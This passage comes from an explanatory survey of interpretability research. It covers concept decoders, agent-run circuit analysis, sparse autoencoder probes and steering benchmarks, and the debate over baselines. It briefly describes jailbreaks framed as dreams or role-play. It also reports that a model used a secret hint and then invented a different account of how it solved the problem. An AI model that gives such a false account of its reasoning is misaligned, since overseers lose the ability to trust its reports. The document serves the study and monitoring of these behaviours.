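Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers divide passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses Llama's activations from the second, and the decoder tries to predict the third. This needs no labels. The decoder learns to predict the actual text rather than what Llama would have written, which is odd for a method meant to predict a model's behaviour, but the results were slightly worse when the researchers used Llama's own continuations instead. In the second stage, they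 freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. LatentQA, the version that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, has the same kind of decoder but no list of concepts. It receives the activations directly and learns to answer questions about them. The team compared the two methods on three kinds of unusual behaviour:

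- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt framed the instructions as part of a dream, the concept decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases, and no other method reached 30%. On another attack, the list of 16 concepts lost so much information that removing it more than tripled the decoder's success.
- **Secret hints.** Llama answered questions such as "What is the 9,950th prime?" with the help of a "top-secret shortcut" in the prompt. When the researchers asked how it had done so, it tended to invent a clever trick. Both decoders revealed the hint far more often, and the concept decoder did best without its list.
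- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added a steering vector for a concept to Llama's activations. The concept decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself.

The results on hints are less impressive than they look, because the decoders read activations from the message that contained the hint. They could answer correctly by detecting the hint, without detecting that Llama had used it.

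A more general objection is that a verbaliser, as a language model, can produce a fluent, plausible answer whether or not the activations support it. In the secret hint test, one LatentQA answer described the shortcut as a pre-calculated list of prime numbers, but there was no such list.

The concept list is meant to make such inventions easier to catch by letting people inspect everything the decoder received. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, though they concede that the reason for a refusal is hard to test directly. The support is weaker than it looks, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future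 events.

The evidence on scaling is mixed too. The decoder generally improved with more training, but the interpretability of its concepts began to level off at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active latents overtook it on interpretability. The team hopes that richer training objectives will help, but until they do, the claim that more computation will keep producing better explanations is a prediction.

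### Agents that run the experiments

Another way to automate the work is to have an agent do what Wang and colleagues did. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. In each round, the agent studied its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as patching an activation or inspecting an attention pattern. It used about 14 tool calls per component.

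The agent's explanations were competitive with the experts' but usually didn't match them fully. A simpler system, which asked the same model to explain a fixed set of results in one step, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers gives the agent no credit for designing better experiments. That is true, but better experiments should eventually improve the answers.

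The comparison with experts has deeper problems. Claude could recite the IOI circuit from memory, down to the numbers of individual heads. But its performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the experimental signal with noise, so it was not relying on memory alone. The experts' answers were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in another model a "previous token" head, but it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 passages.

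Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and AI systems have since become much better at research, so the finding that autonomy adds little may already be out of date. But the problem of memorised answers will probably get worse, because newer models were trained on more of the field's papers. Researchers will need new circuits to test agents on, and someone will have to establish the right answers first.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

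Wang and colleagues studied how one small model handles one kind of sentence, and their claims were specific enough for others to test and find faults in. Researchers can use a concept decoder to get answers about almost any prompt, but often nobody can tell whether those answers are right.

One of Transluce's examples shows how the two kinds of work can complement each other. Llama often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This would be weak evidence by itself, like the evidence about legal liability, but Meng and colleagues had already found that date-related neurons contribute to the error and that suppressing them corrects it. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment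 for the refusals.

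## What the 2025 results on sparse autoencoders showed

Attribution graphs and concept decoders both depend on the idea behind sparse autoencoders, which is that a few items from a learned dictionary can describe what a model is representing. In the first three months of 2025, researchers published three comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods performed better in all three. The comparisons are not fully independent, because Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on two of them.

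### The prediction

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but they can test whether the dictionary helps with a task. In two of the studies, the task was to train probes that still work on data unlike their training data.

An ordinary linear probe, which these studies call dense, gives a weight to every number in the activation *h*. A sparse probe uses the latents *z* instead and gives a weight to only *k* of them:

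$$s_{\text{dense}} = w\cdot h + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i\in S} w_i z_i + b, \quad |S| = k$$

Researchers typically choose the set *S* by calculating each latent's average activation on positive and on negative examples, then keeping the *k* latents with the largest difference.

Suppose the harmful requests in a training set are instructions and the harmless ones are questions. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn to rely on question marks as well as harm. It will then do well on more data from the same source but miss harmful requests phrased as questions. If latents are clean concepts, a probe that uses only the latent for harmful requests can't make this mistake. It might do slightly worse on familiar data, but it should generalise better.

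### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this prediction on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. Their probes had to recognise prompts in which the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also turned some alarming requests into harmless ones by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

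Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe | Familiar data | New data and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best latent sometimes came close |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Still below the dense probe |
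| Dense, but trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on real activations | 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The sparse probes matched the dense one on familiar data but did worse on new data, the reverse of the prediction. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, but further training on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

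The probe trained on reconstructions could draw on every latent, so using too few latents can't explain its poor result. The autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, and this loss hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more on new ones.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them in a distorted way, which better autoencoders could fix. It may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the relevant ones. Or harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would produce a poor sparse probe. The researchers guess that several of these are true. They also became less sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a dense probe on this task. The result is therefore fairly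 weak evidence about whether latents are real features, though it is still good evidence about which tool to use for a monitor.

The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The dense probe therefore benefited from a clean-up that the autoencoders had made possible, which biases the comparison slightly against the autoencoders.

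### Probes on 113 datasets

One task could be an unlucky choice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks, from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor, so they tested four difficult conditions:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
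- unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% positive examples
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance because the researchers had translated them or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters

For the first two conditions, the researchers asked how much sparse autoencoders would help someone who already has good tools. This person tries five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and keeps the one that does best on validation examples. The researchers recorded that method's score on separate test examples, then repeated the process with sparse autoencoder probes among the options. They call this the "quiver of arrows". Adding the autoencoder probes can lower the test score. If an autoencoder probe scores 0.92 in validation and the best standard method scores 0.90,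 the person will pick the autoencoder probe, even if it then scores 0.88 in the test and the standard method would have scored 0.89.

With plenty of balanced data, the process selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, scores did not improve meaningfully at any setting. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the test data have changed, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression under those conditions. The autoencoder probe did no better with wrong labels and often generalised worse to changed data.

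One latent that looked clean failed on French text. It scored 0.99 at detecting whether a text contained the phrase "living room", but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English text but suggested a more general concept than the latent had learned.

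The team also found several apparent successes for autoencoders, but most shrank when it improved the baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When they applied Anthropic's approach to 60 of the datasets, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. But these probes could now use the whole prompt, while the baselines still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the win rate dropped to 8.7%.

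In another case, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A panel of three language models judged 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors. However, the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels. Kantamneni and colleagues do not regard their study as a wholesale critique of sparse autoencoders. They point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

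### AxBench

Probes only detect a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested whether methods could make a model talk about one. The team, which included Christopher Potts, compared methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the user's instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

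$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero, as when a fluent answer ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | Not tested | 0.676 |
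| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, latent that the concept came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method. Researchers average the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and use the result as a direction. Here it needed at most 144 examples per concept and no autoencoder.

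Prompting's lead in steering is unsurprising, because companies train these models to follow prompts. The comparison with difference in means is fairer, and the autoencoders lost it by a modest margin. Both methods scored poorly on a scale that goes up to 2, so AxBench's results are at least as discouraging for steering with activations in general as for autoencoders. A linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than the autoencoders, so a direction that works for detecting a concept does not necessarily work for steering.

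The two autoencoder rows suggest a problem with the labels. Although Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written descriptions of the latents, a latent often failed to detect the concept in its own description. When they used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They accept that the autoencoders' poor results partly reflect bad descriptions, which tend to mention particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

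### Choosing latents for steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) think a better way of labelling latents can help with steering too. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several forums, steering then worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

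Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their paper's full title that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but they acknowledge that prompting still does better. Their test was also easier in one important respect, because Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list of concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only latents with a good match. Their results show that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for the concept a developer needs.

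Researchers often hope that a dictionary people can understand will also be good for controlling a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 autoencoders on three models. They scored each autoencoder's interpretability with the usual automated test of its latents' descriptions, and measured steering as AxBench does. The rankings by interpretability and by steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Leaving ties aside, this means the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

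The team then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. These latents steered 52.5% better than those chosen by the best earlier method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. The study compared whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a more interpretable latent steers better than a less interpretable one in the same autoencoder. But it does suggest that anyone steering a model should select latents for their effects, not for how easily people can describe them.

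### Known features and random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations, because the correct answer for a real model is unknown. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by adding up about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions were active thousands of times more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. They then trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage researchers don't have with a real model.

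All four autoencoder designs tested captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of which were among the most common. The fourth, the top-*k* design, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all directions were equally common, top-*k* recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions. The bias towards common features is especially a problem for safety work, since a model may represent its most worrying features only rarely.

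The artificial directions were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text, so the percentages don't carry over directly to language models. For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions they had largely fixed at random. In the version that did best, each latent's direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

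These numbers look devastating, but "random" is a generous description of that version. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction *r* is almost unrelated to any particular direction *d* that training might look for. The latent can still move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,d$$

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with *d*. So there was room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the scores for editing facts fell to around 0.6, and in one design the share of variation captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

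The sparse probing test gives the strongest support for their warning. Completely frozen directions scored 0.70 when the probe could use a single latent, the same as normally trained ones at that level of sparsity. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck, so finding a latent that tracks a concept is little evidence that the autoencoder found a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

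### Better autoencoders or a better test

Evidence that newer designs do better was mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about the newest, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It reduces absorption, a fault in which a general latent unexpectedly fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent activates instead. However, Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the artificial features, well behind the older top-*k* design.

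Another reply is that these studies tested autoencoders on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that researchers have already named a concept when they try to detect it, steer towards it or make a model unlearn it, and that there are many other good ways to act on a named concept. Autoencoders should be more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. Mistakes also do less damage in that use, because researchers can check a suggestion against the data before relying on it.

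This argument fits much of the evidence. Google DeepMind's researchers learned about the question marks from a latent, and doubt they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues first found the grammar dataset's errors with an autoencoder, then found that logistic regression could also reveal them.

Peng and colleagues are less convincing about why the probes failed. They say that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a probe should do worse with it. This explains a loss on familiar data, but the original prediction was that having less information would help on new data, because the probe would have fewer accidental patterns to learn. Tasks where the target is known in advance also matter a great deal for safety. A company that monitors its model for requests about weapons knows what it is looking for, so the negative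 results apply to that job. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found linear probes better than autoencoder probes at detecting deception.

Autoencoders have also outperformed other methods on a few known tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and beat the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard most such successes as niche or contrived. They note that "is a regular expression" is the kind of simple concept an autoencoder probably finds easily.

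### What the teams did next

Google DeepMind had been one of the method's main backers. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of autoencoders for Gemma 2, hoping to enable more ambitious interpretability research (Google DeepMind, 2024). By March 2025 the team had decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment would not have justified this decision on its own. They were more troubled by the pattern across several groups' results, because if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find convincing cases where they outperformed other methods. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

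The team planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on model organisms of deception and on reasoning models. It also began to take simple probes more seriously, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and did not tell others to stop working on them. But it advised those who continued to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on the flaws that make autoencoders fail at practical tasks. By the time *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared on 1 December, the team had spent much of the year moving away from reverse-engineering as a whole.

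On 19 December 2025 the same team released Gemma Scope 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the tools cover every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

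The release of Gemma Scope 2 is consistent with the team's earlier decision, which was to stop prioritising improvements to the method, not to stop using it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the researchers have deprioritised basic work on autoencoders and says they still hope the tools will be useful to the community. The release also reflects what they had learned by March. Every autoencoder for a base model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model, and the training penalises latents that are active too often and uses a form of the Matryoshka method. The company's public announcement is much more enthusiastic, comparing the tools to a microscope and saying they let researchers see what models are "thinking about".

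Other groups moved in different directions, though it is hard to say how much the negative results influenced them. Gao had led OpenAI's work training autoencoders on GPT-4, and in 2025 his team published its sparse transformers. Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere continued with parameter decomposition, and Transluce developed its concept decoders. Wu and colleagues at Stanford released dictionaries as large as an autoencoder's, but specified the concepts in advance. Academic researchers kept testing and repairing autoencoders, and in December 2025 Nanda himself co-wrote a toolkit that uses them to analyse datasets.

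Anthropic kept to something close to the original approach the longest. It based its 2025 attribution graphs on transcoders, which Smith and colleagues had been pessimistic about along with autoencoders. It also used latents alongside simpler steering vectors when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shone and Dunlap's 2026 findings on single neurons could make a learned dictionary less necessary. The same year, Lindsey announced that the team would put more effort into work with near-term safety benefits.

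## Beating baselines as the measure of progress

Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders largely because simpler methods kept beating them. Researchers who accept the same results still disagree about what losing to a baseline shows, and therefore about whether this was a good reason to move away.

### Why researchers want a score they can lose

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* begins its case for baselines with how easily researchers fool themselves. An explanation of a network tends to convince the person who found it, and the paper doesn't accept a lower reconstruction error as evidence that an autoencoder has become more useful. Comparing interpretability methods only with each other can also mislead, because the best of five autoencoders may still steer a model worse than a well-written prompt. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call such comparisons "grading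 on a curve" in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful requests because they wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They also thought autoencoders might have an advantage on it. Even coming close to the baseline in a different way would have encouraged them, presumably because a method that makes different mistakes can still add something. A failed attempt also provides a test for later versions, as when an unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues became part of SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders.

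### What a loss shows

Sam Marks of Anthropic discussed these results with Nanda on X and copied the exchange under the March 2025 post. He thinks that when a simple baseline does as well as an interpretability method, people should consider two conclusions. The task may have been easier than it looked, which would make the method's success weaker evidence for the method. Tasks where interpretability beats the alternatives may also be rarer than people thought, which would make the whole field less important.

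How much of each update to make depends on the baseline. When semantic search did well in the auditing experiment, Marks made almost entirely the second update, because the result showed that people could understand training data without interpretability better than he had realised. When Kantamneni and colleagues found that a logistic regression probe could also expose faults in a dataset, he mostly moved credit from autoencoders to another interpretability tool, since the researchers were examining what the probe had learned.

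Marks's third example was a setback for his own work. His group had used a method called SHIFT on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied on gender as a clue. A person looked through the latents the classifier depended on and removed those that seemed to be about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder problems, but he still thought the argument for it was sound.

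He does not count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only to classify and never examine its direction. On that view, the fact that probes beat the autoencoders counts against interpretability in general. Nanda's team, however, now includes probes in its own work, so the result supports its broader programme of using models' internals, even though it counts against explaining them.

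Marks also doubted that the harmful-request experiment had tested autoencoders themselves, because its result also depended on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt that assumption. Marks would prefer to have a person read the latents' descriptions and bar the probe from using irrelevant latents, which would at least use the understanding that autoencoders are meant to provide. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so doing worse than the baselines at it counts against a method whose justification is practical. He would have been satisfied with a narrow loss, but he thought the size of the gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

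Marks is more persuasive about what the experiment measured, and Nanda is more persuasive about what a team should do next. Smith and colleagues had worried more about the shortage of wins than about any single loss, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a method that is a big step forward would beat the baselines on 40% of reasonable tasks, and one that isn't would beat them on 10%. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the method is a big step forward should drop only to 40% after one loss, but to about 12% after losses in five independent tests. The real studies overlapped, so their results are weaker evidence than five independent losses would be. The calculation also doesn't show whether a later version could fix the problem, which Smith and colleagues find extremely hard to judge.

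The result of a comparison also depends on what the baseline is allowed to use. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable when developers cannot collect data that isolates the behaviour they want to remove. For example, a model might tell people what it believes is correct or what it expects them to believe is correct. If the two answers agree throughout the training data, an ordinary classifier cannot learn to distinguish the two behaviours. But he argues in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* that standard machine learning is better for problems that developers can easily detect from behaviour.

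One person replied that developers would be unlikely to face such a shortage of data if they put as much effort into collecting it as they would have put into interpretability. This objection is important because a test that forbids new data may exclude the strongest competitor. But a win under realistic restrictions can be informative even on a small problem. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks argues that solving even a toy problem that nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real.

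### Hullman's test of the task

Jessica Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* (2026), accepts that researchers should test their methods on concrete tasks but thinks they have not said what a concrete task is. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe a dozen different tasks. To make it one task, researchers have to specify:

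- the possible states of the world, such as whether the training data included toxic comments
- the actions available, such as flagging the model or clearing it
- the information the auditor sees
- the payoff for each combination of action and state
- how often each state occurs, and how it relates to the information

They can then calculate how much the information could possibly help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compare two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each state is, and the other also sees the information, *x*, and uses it perfectly. With *a* for the action, *s* for the state and *u* for the payoff, the value of the information is

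$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big]$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An auditor examines 100 models, 30 of which trained on toxic text. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all the available evidence about a model, including its activations, amounts to "suspicious" or "unsuspicious":

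| Evidence | Toxic training | Clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 24 | 14 |
| Unsuspicious | 6 | 56 |

If each correct decision scores one point, an auditor who ignores the evidence should clear every model and will score 70. An ideal auditor flags the suspicious ones and scores 80, so the evidence is worth 10 points. If real auditors score 74 without an explanation and 77 with one, the explanation adds only three points, but that is half of the six they could still have gained.

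Now suppose that missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Clearing the 62 unsuspicious models would incur a penalty of 60 for the six misses, while flagging them would incur a penalty of 56 for the false alarms. The ideal auditor should therefore flag every model whatever the evidence. No explanation could help with this version of the task, so we could learn nothing about a method from its failure to help.

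Hullman concludes that the task sets the ceiling and that no explanation can raise it, because an explanation only reorganises existing information. This is less straightforward for audits than for most uses of explanations because, as Gao stresses, two models can produce the same text by different mechanisms, so an explanation based on activations may reveal something that the text does not. The ceiling holds only if the information includes the activations, as it did in the example. For a large model, it would be very hard to calculate what an ideal reasoner could learn from them.

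Guo and colleagues tried their framework on a small audit. They trained one transformer on data with toxic comments and another on data without them, then showed a judge between one and five of the most important autoencoder latents. The latents raised the judge's accuracy by between 0 and 4 percentage points. This small gain is weak evidence against autoencoders, because the first three latents already contained nearly all the information the researchers estimated was available, and the judge failed to use most of it. The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of people, so it is unclear whether human auditors would have done better.

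The framework also helps show why explanations often fail to help people. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. In one experiment they reanalysed, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that supposedly influenced the AI raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. A study that compared the real highlights only with no highlights would have overstated their benefit.

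Another common fault, according to Hullman, is that researchers tell participants to aim for one thing and then score them on another. Her approach would prevent this, but it requires a known right answer. Researchers know which model they trained on toxic text but not which production models have developed hidden goals, so for the hardest safety questions they would still have to run the test on model organisms.

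### What makes interpretability actionable

Orgad and colleagues propose a broader standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". An action is a decision that a person makes because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. That last condition builds a baseline into the definition. If a developer would have fixed a fault the same way after reading only the model's answers, an explanation of the fault wasn't actionable, even if it was correct.

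The objective can be something other than AI safety, such as helping a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis or helping an engineer improve a model's performance. Orgad and colleagues also treat actionability as a matter of degree, with two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to instructions someone could implement. Validation is how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A detailed but untested proposal is high on concreteness and low on validation.

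Under their checklist, researchers name a goal and an audience, propose an action, and test it in a realistic setting against methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also check whether the result holds across models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Hullman objects that such guidance is still too loose to show whether a particular test succeeded. The definition is more useful for planning a project than for deciding between two methods.

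Orgad and colleagues would keep exploratory work, but they think the field rewards applications too little, because reviewers can dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering" and accept a new method with no demonstrated use.

### The objection that scores crowd out understanding

The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), worries about the opposite bias. He describes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about a model and one for improving a chosen metric. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both, but he expects the second to dominate because a metric is easier to read. Interpretability methods also require access to a model's internals and work to analyse them, while the methods they compete with require neither. He expects the surviving projects to be those that improved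 the metric, whether or not researchers learned anything from them.

Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, announced in May 2026, which include an activation verbaliser. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the verbaliser might describe something the activation does not contain. Yogesh therefore thinks such tools may fail by both measures, since they offer no mechanism to inspect and, when used as monitors, can report thoughts the model did not have.

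The general worry is reasonable, but the example doesn't support it very well. Yogesh does not show that a task score led Anthropic to choose this method over a more transparent one. A well-designed task could also expose invented explanations, for instance by asking the verbaliser about information that researchers know is absent. The argument about overhead is weaker still, because a developer who adopts the method will face much of the same overhead.

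Nanda and colleagues also require less than Yogesh suggests. They consider baseline comparisons crucial when the contribution is a new method, but an explanation of something that matters for safety mainly has to make a prediction that could have failed. In one project they supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found latents that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that way to simple questions.

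That result would mean little as a benchmark score, because there are many ways to find a vector that interferes with "I don't know". Nanda and colleagues were impressed because the search that found the latents had made no reference to refusing to answer. This is a good reply to the claim that metrics must replace understanding, but readers still need to know how researchers found a result to tell what its score means, and researchers under pressure to show results may not look that closely.

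### New methods or existing ones

Nanda and colleagues apply the same standard when deciding whether researchers should invent new methods. They think better methods are a high priority, but only for tasks on which the standard ones have failed. Researchers should then compare the new method with existing ones, and can keep improving its score as long as they guard against overfitting to a few examples. The team also welcomes new datasets and software that would make this work easier.

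A new problem often doesn't need a new method, because nobody has properly tried the existing ones on it. Finding out which of them works is a contribution in itself. Whether a method counts as simple depends on what a team already has. Attribution graphs take a lot of resources if the team must first train a transcoder, but they should be a standard tool for a team that already has one.

The rule disadvantages approaches that may need years before they beat any baseline. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. Their examples of research that proved useful later include a 2021 paper in which Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored information. The paper recommended no particular action, but it helped inspire methods for editing facts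 in models, which others published from 2022. Orgad and colleagues also cite the influence of induction heads on Mamba, the rival architecture mentioned earlier. These cases support patience, but the first applications followed within a few years, and both cases began with findings about models rather than methods that had repeatedly lost to baselines.

Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but argue that identifying which ideas deserve persistence is harder than persisting with them. Marks is more sceptical of waiting. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. His argument seems right for monitoring but less convincing for ruling out hidden goals, which requires a much more reliable tool.

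For slower approaches, it would make sense to track whether they are closing the gap to the baseline rather than require them to beat it. This would distinguish methods that are improving from those that aren't, but a method whose value comes all at once would still look bad until it worked.

### A method built for a task

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the training method described earlier, shows what the pragmatic rule can produce. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue, such as a hint that it is in training, without changing the data, for cases where every training example contains the cue and developers can't realistically remove it. According to Nanda and colleagues, who supervised the work, Casademunt and Juang went through several unsuccessful methods and candidate datasets before finding one that worked.

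*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes the final version. Researchers look for directions that represent unwanted concepts, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. They apply PCA to the differences between the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A person reads examples for each direction and chooses which to remove. The researchers then repeat the fine-tuning from the original model with those directions ablated:

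$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

The columns of *V* are perpendicular directions of length one that span the unwanted concepts. If *h* = (3, 4, 2) and the only unwanted direction is (0, 1, 0), removing it gives (3, 0, 2). The removed part can no longer affect the output at that point, so training doesn't push the model to use it. The finished model runs without any ablation.

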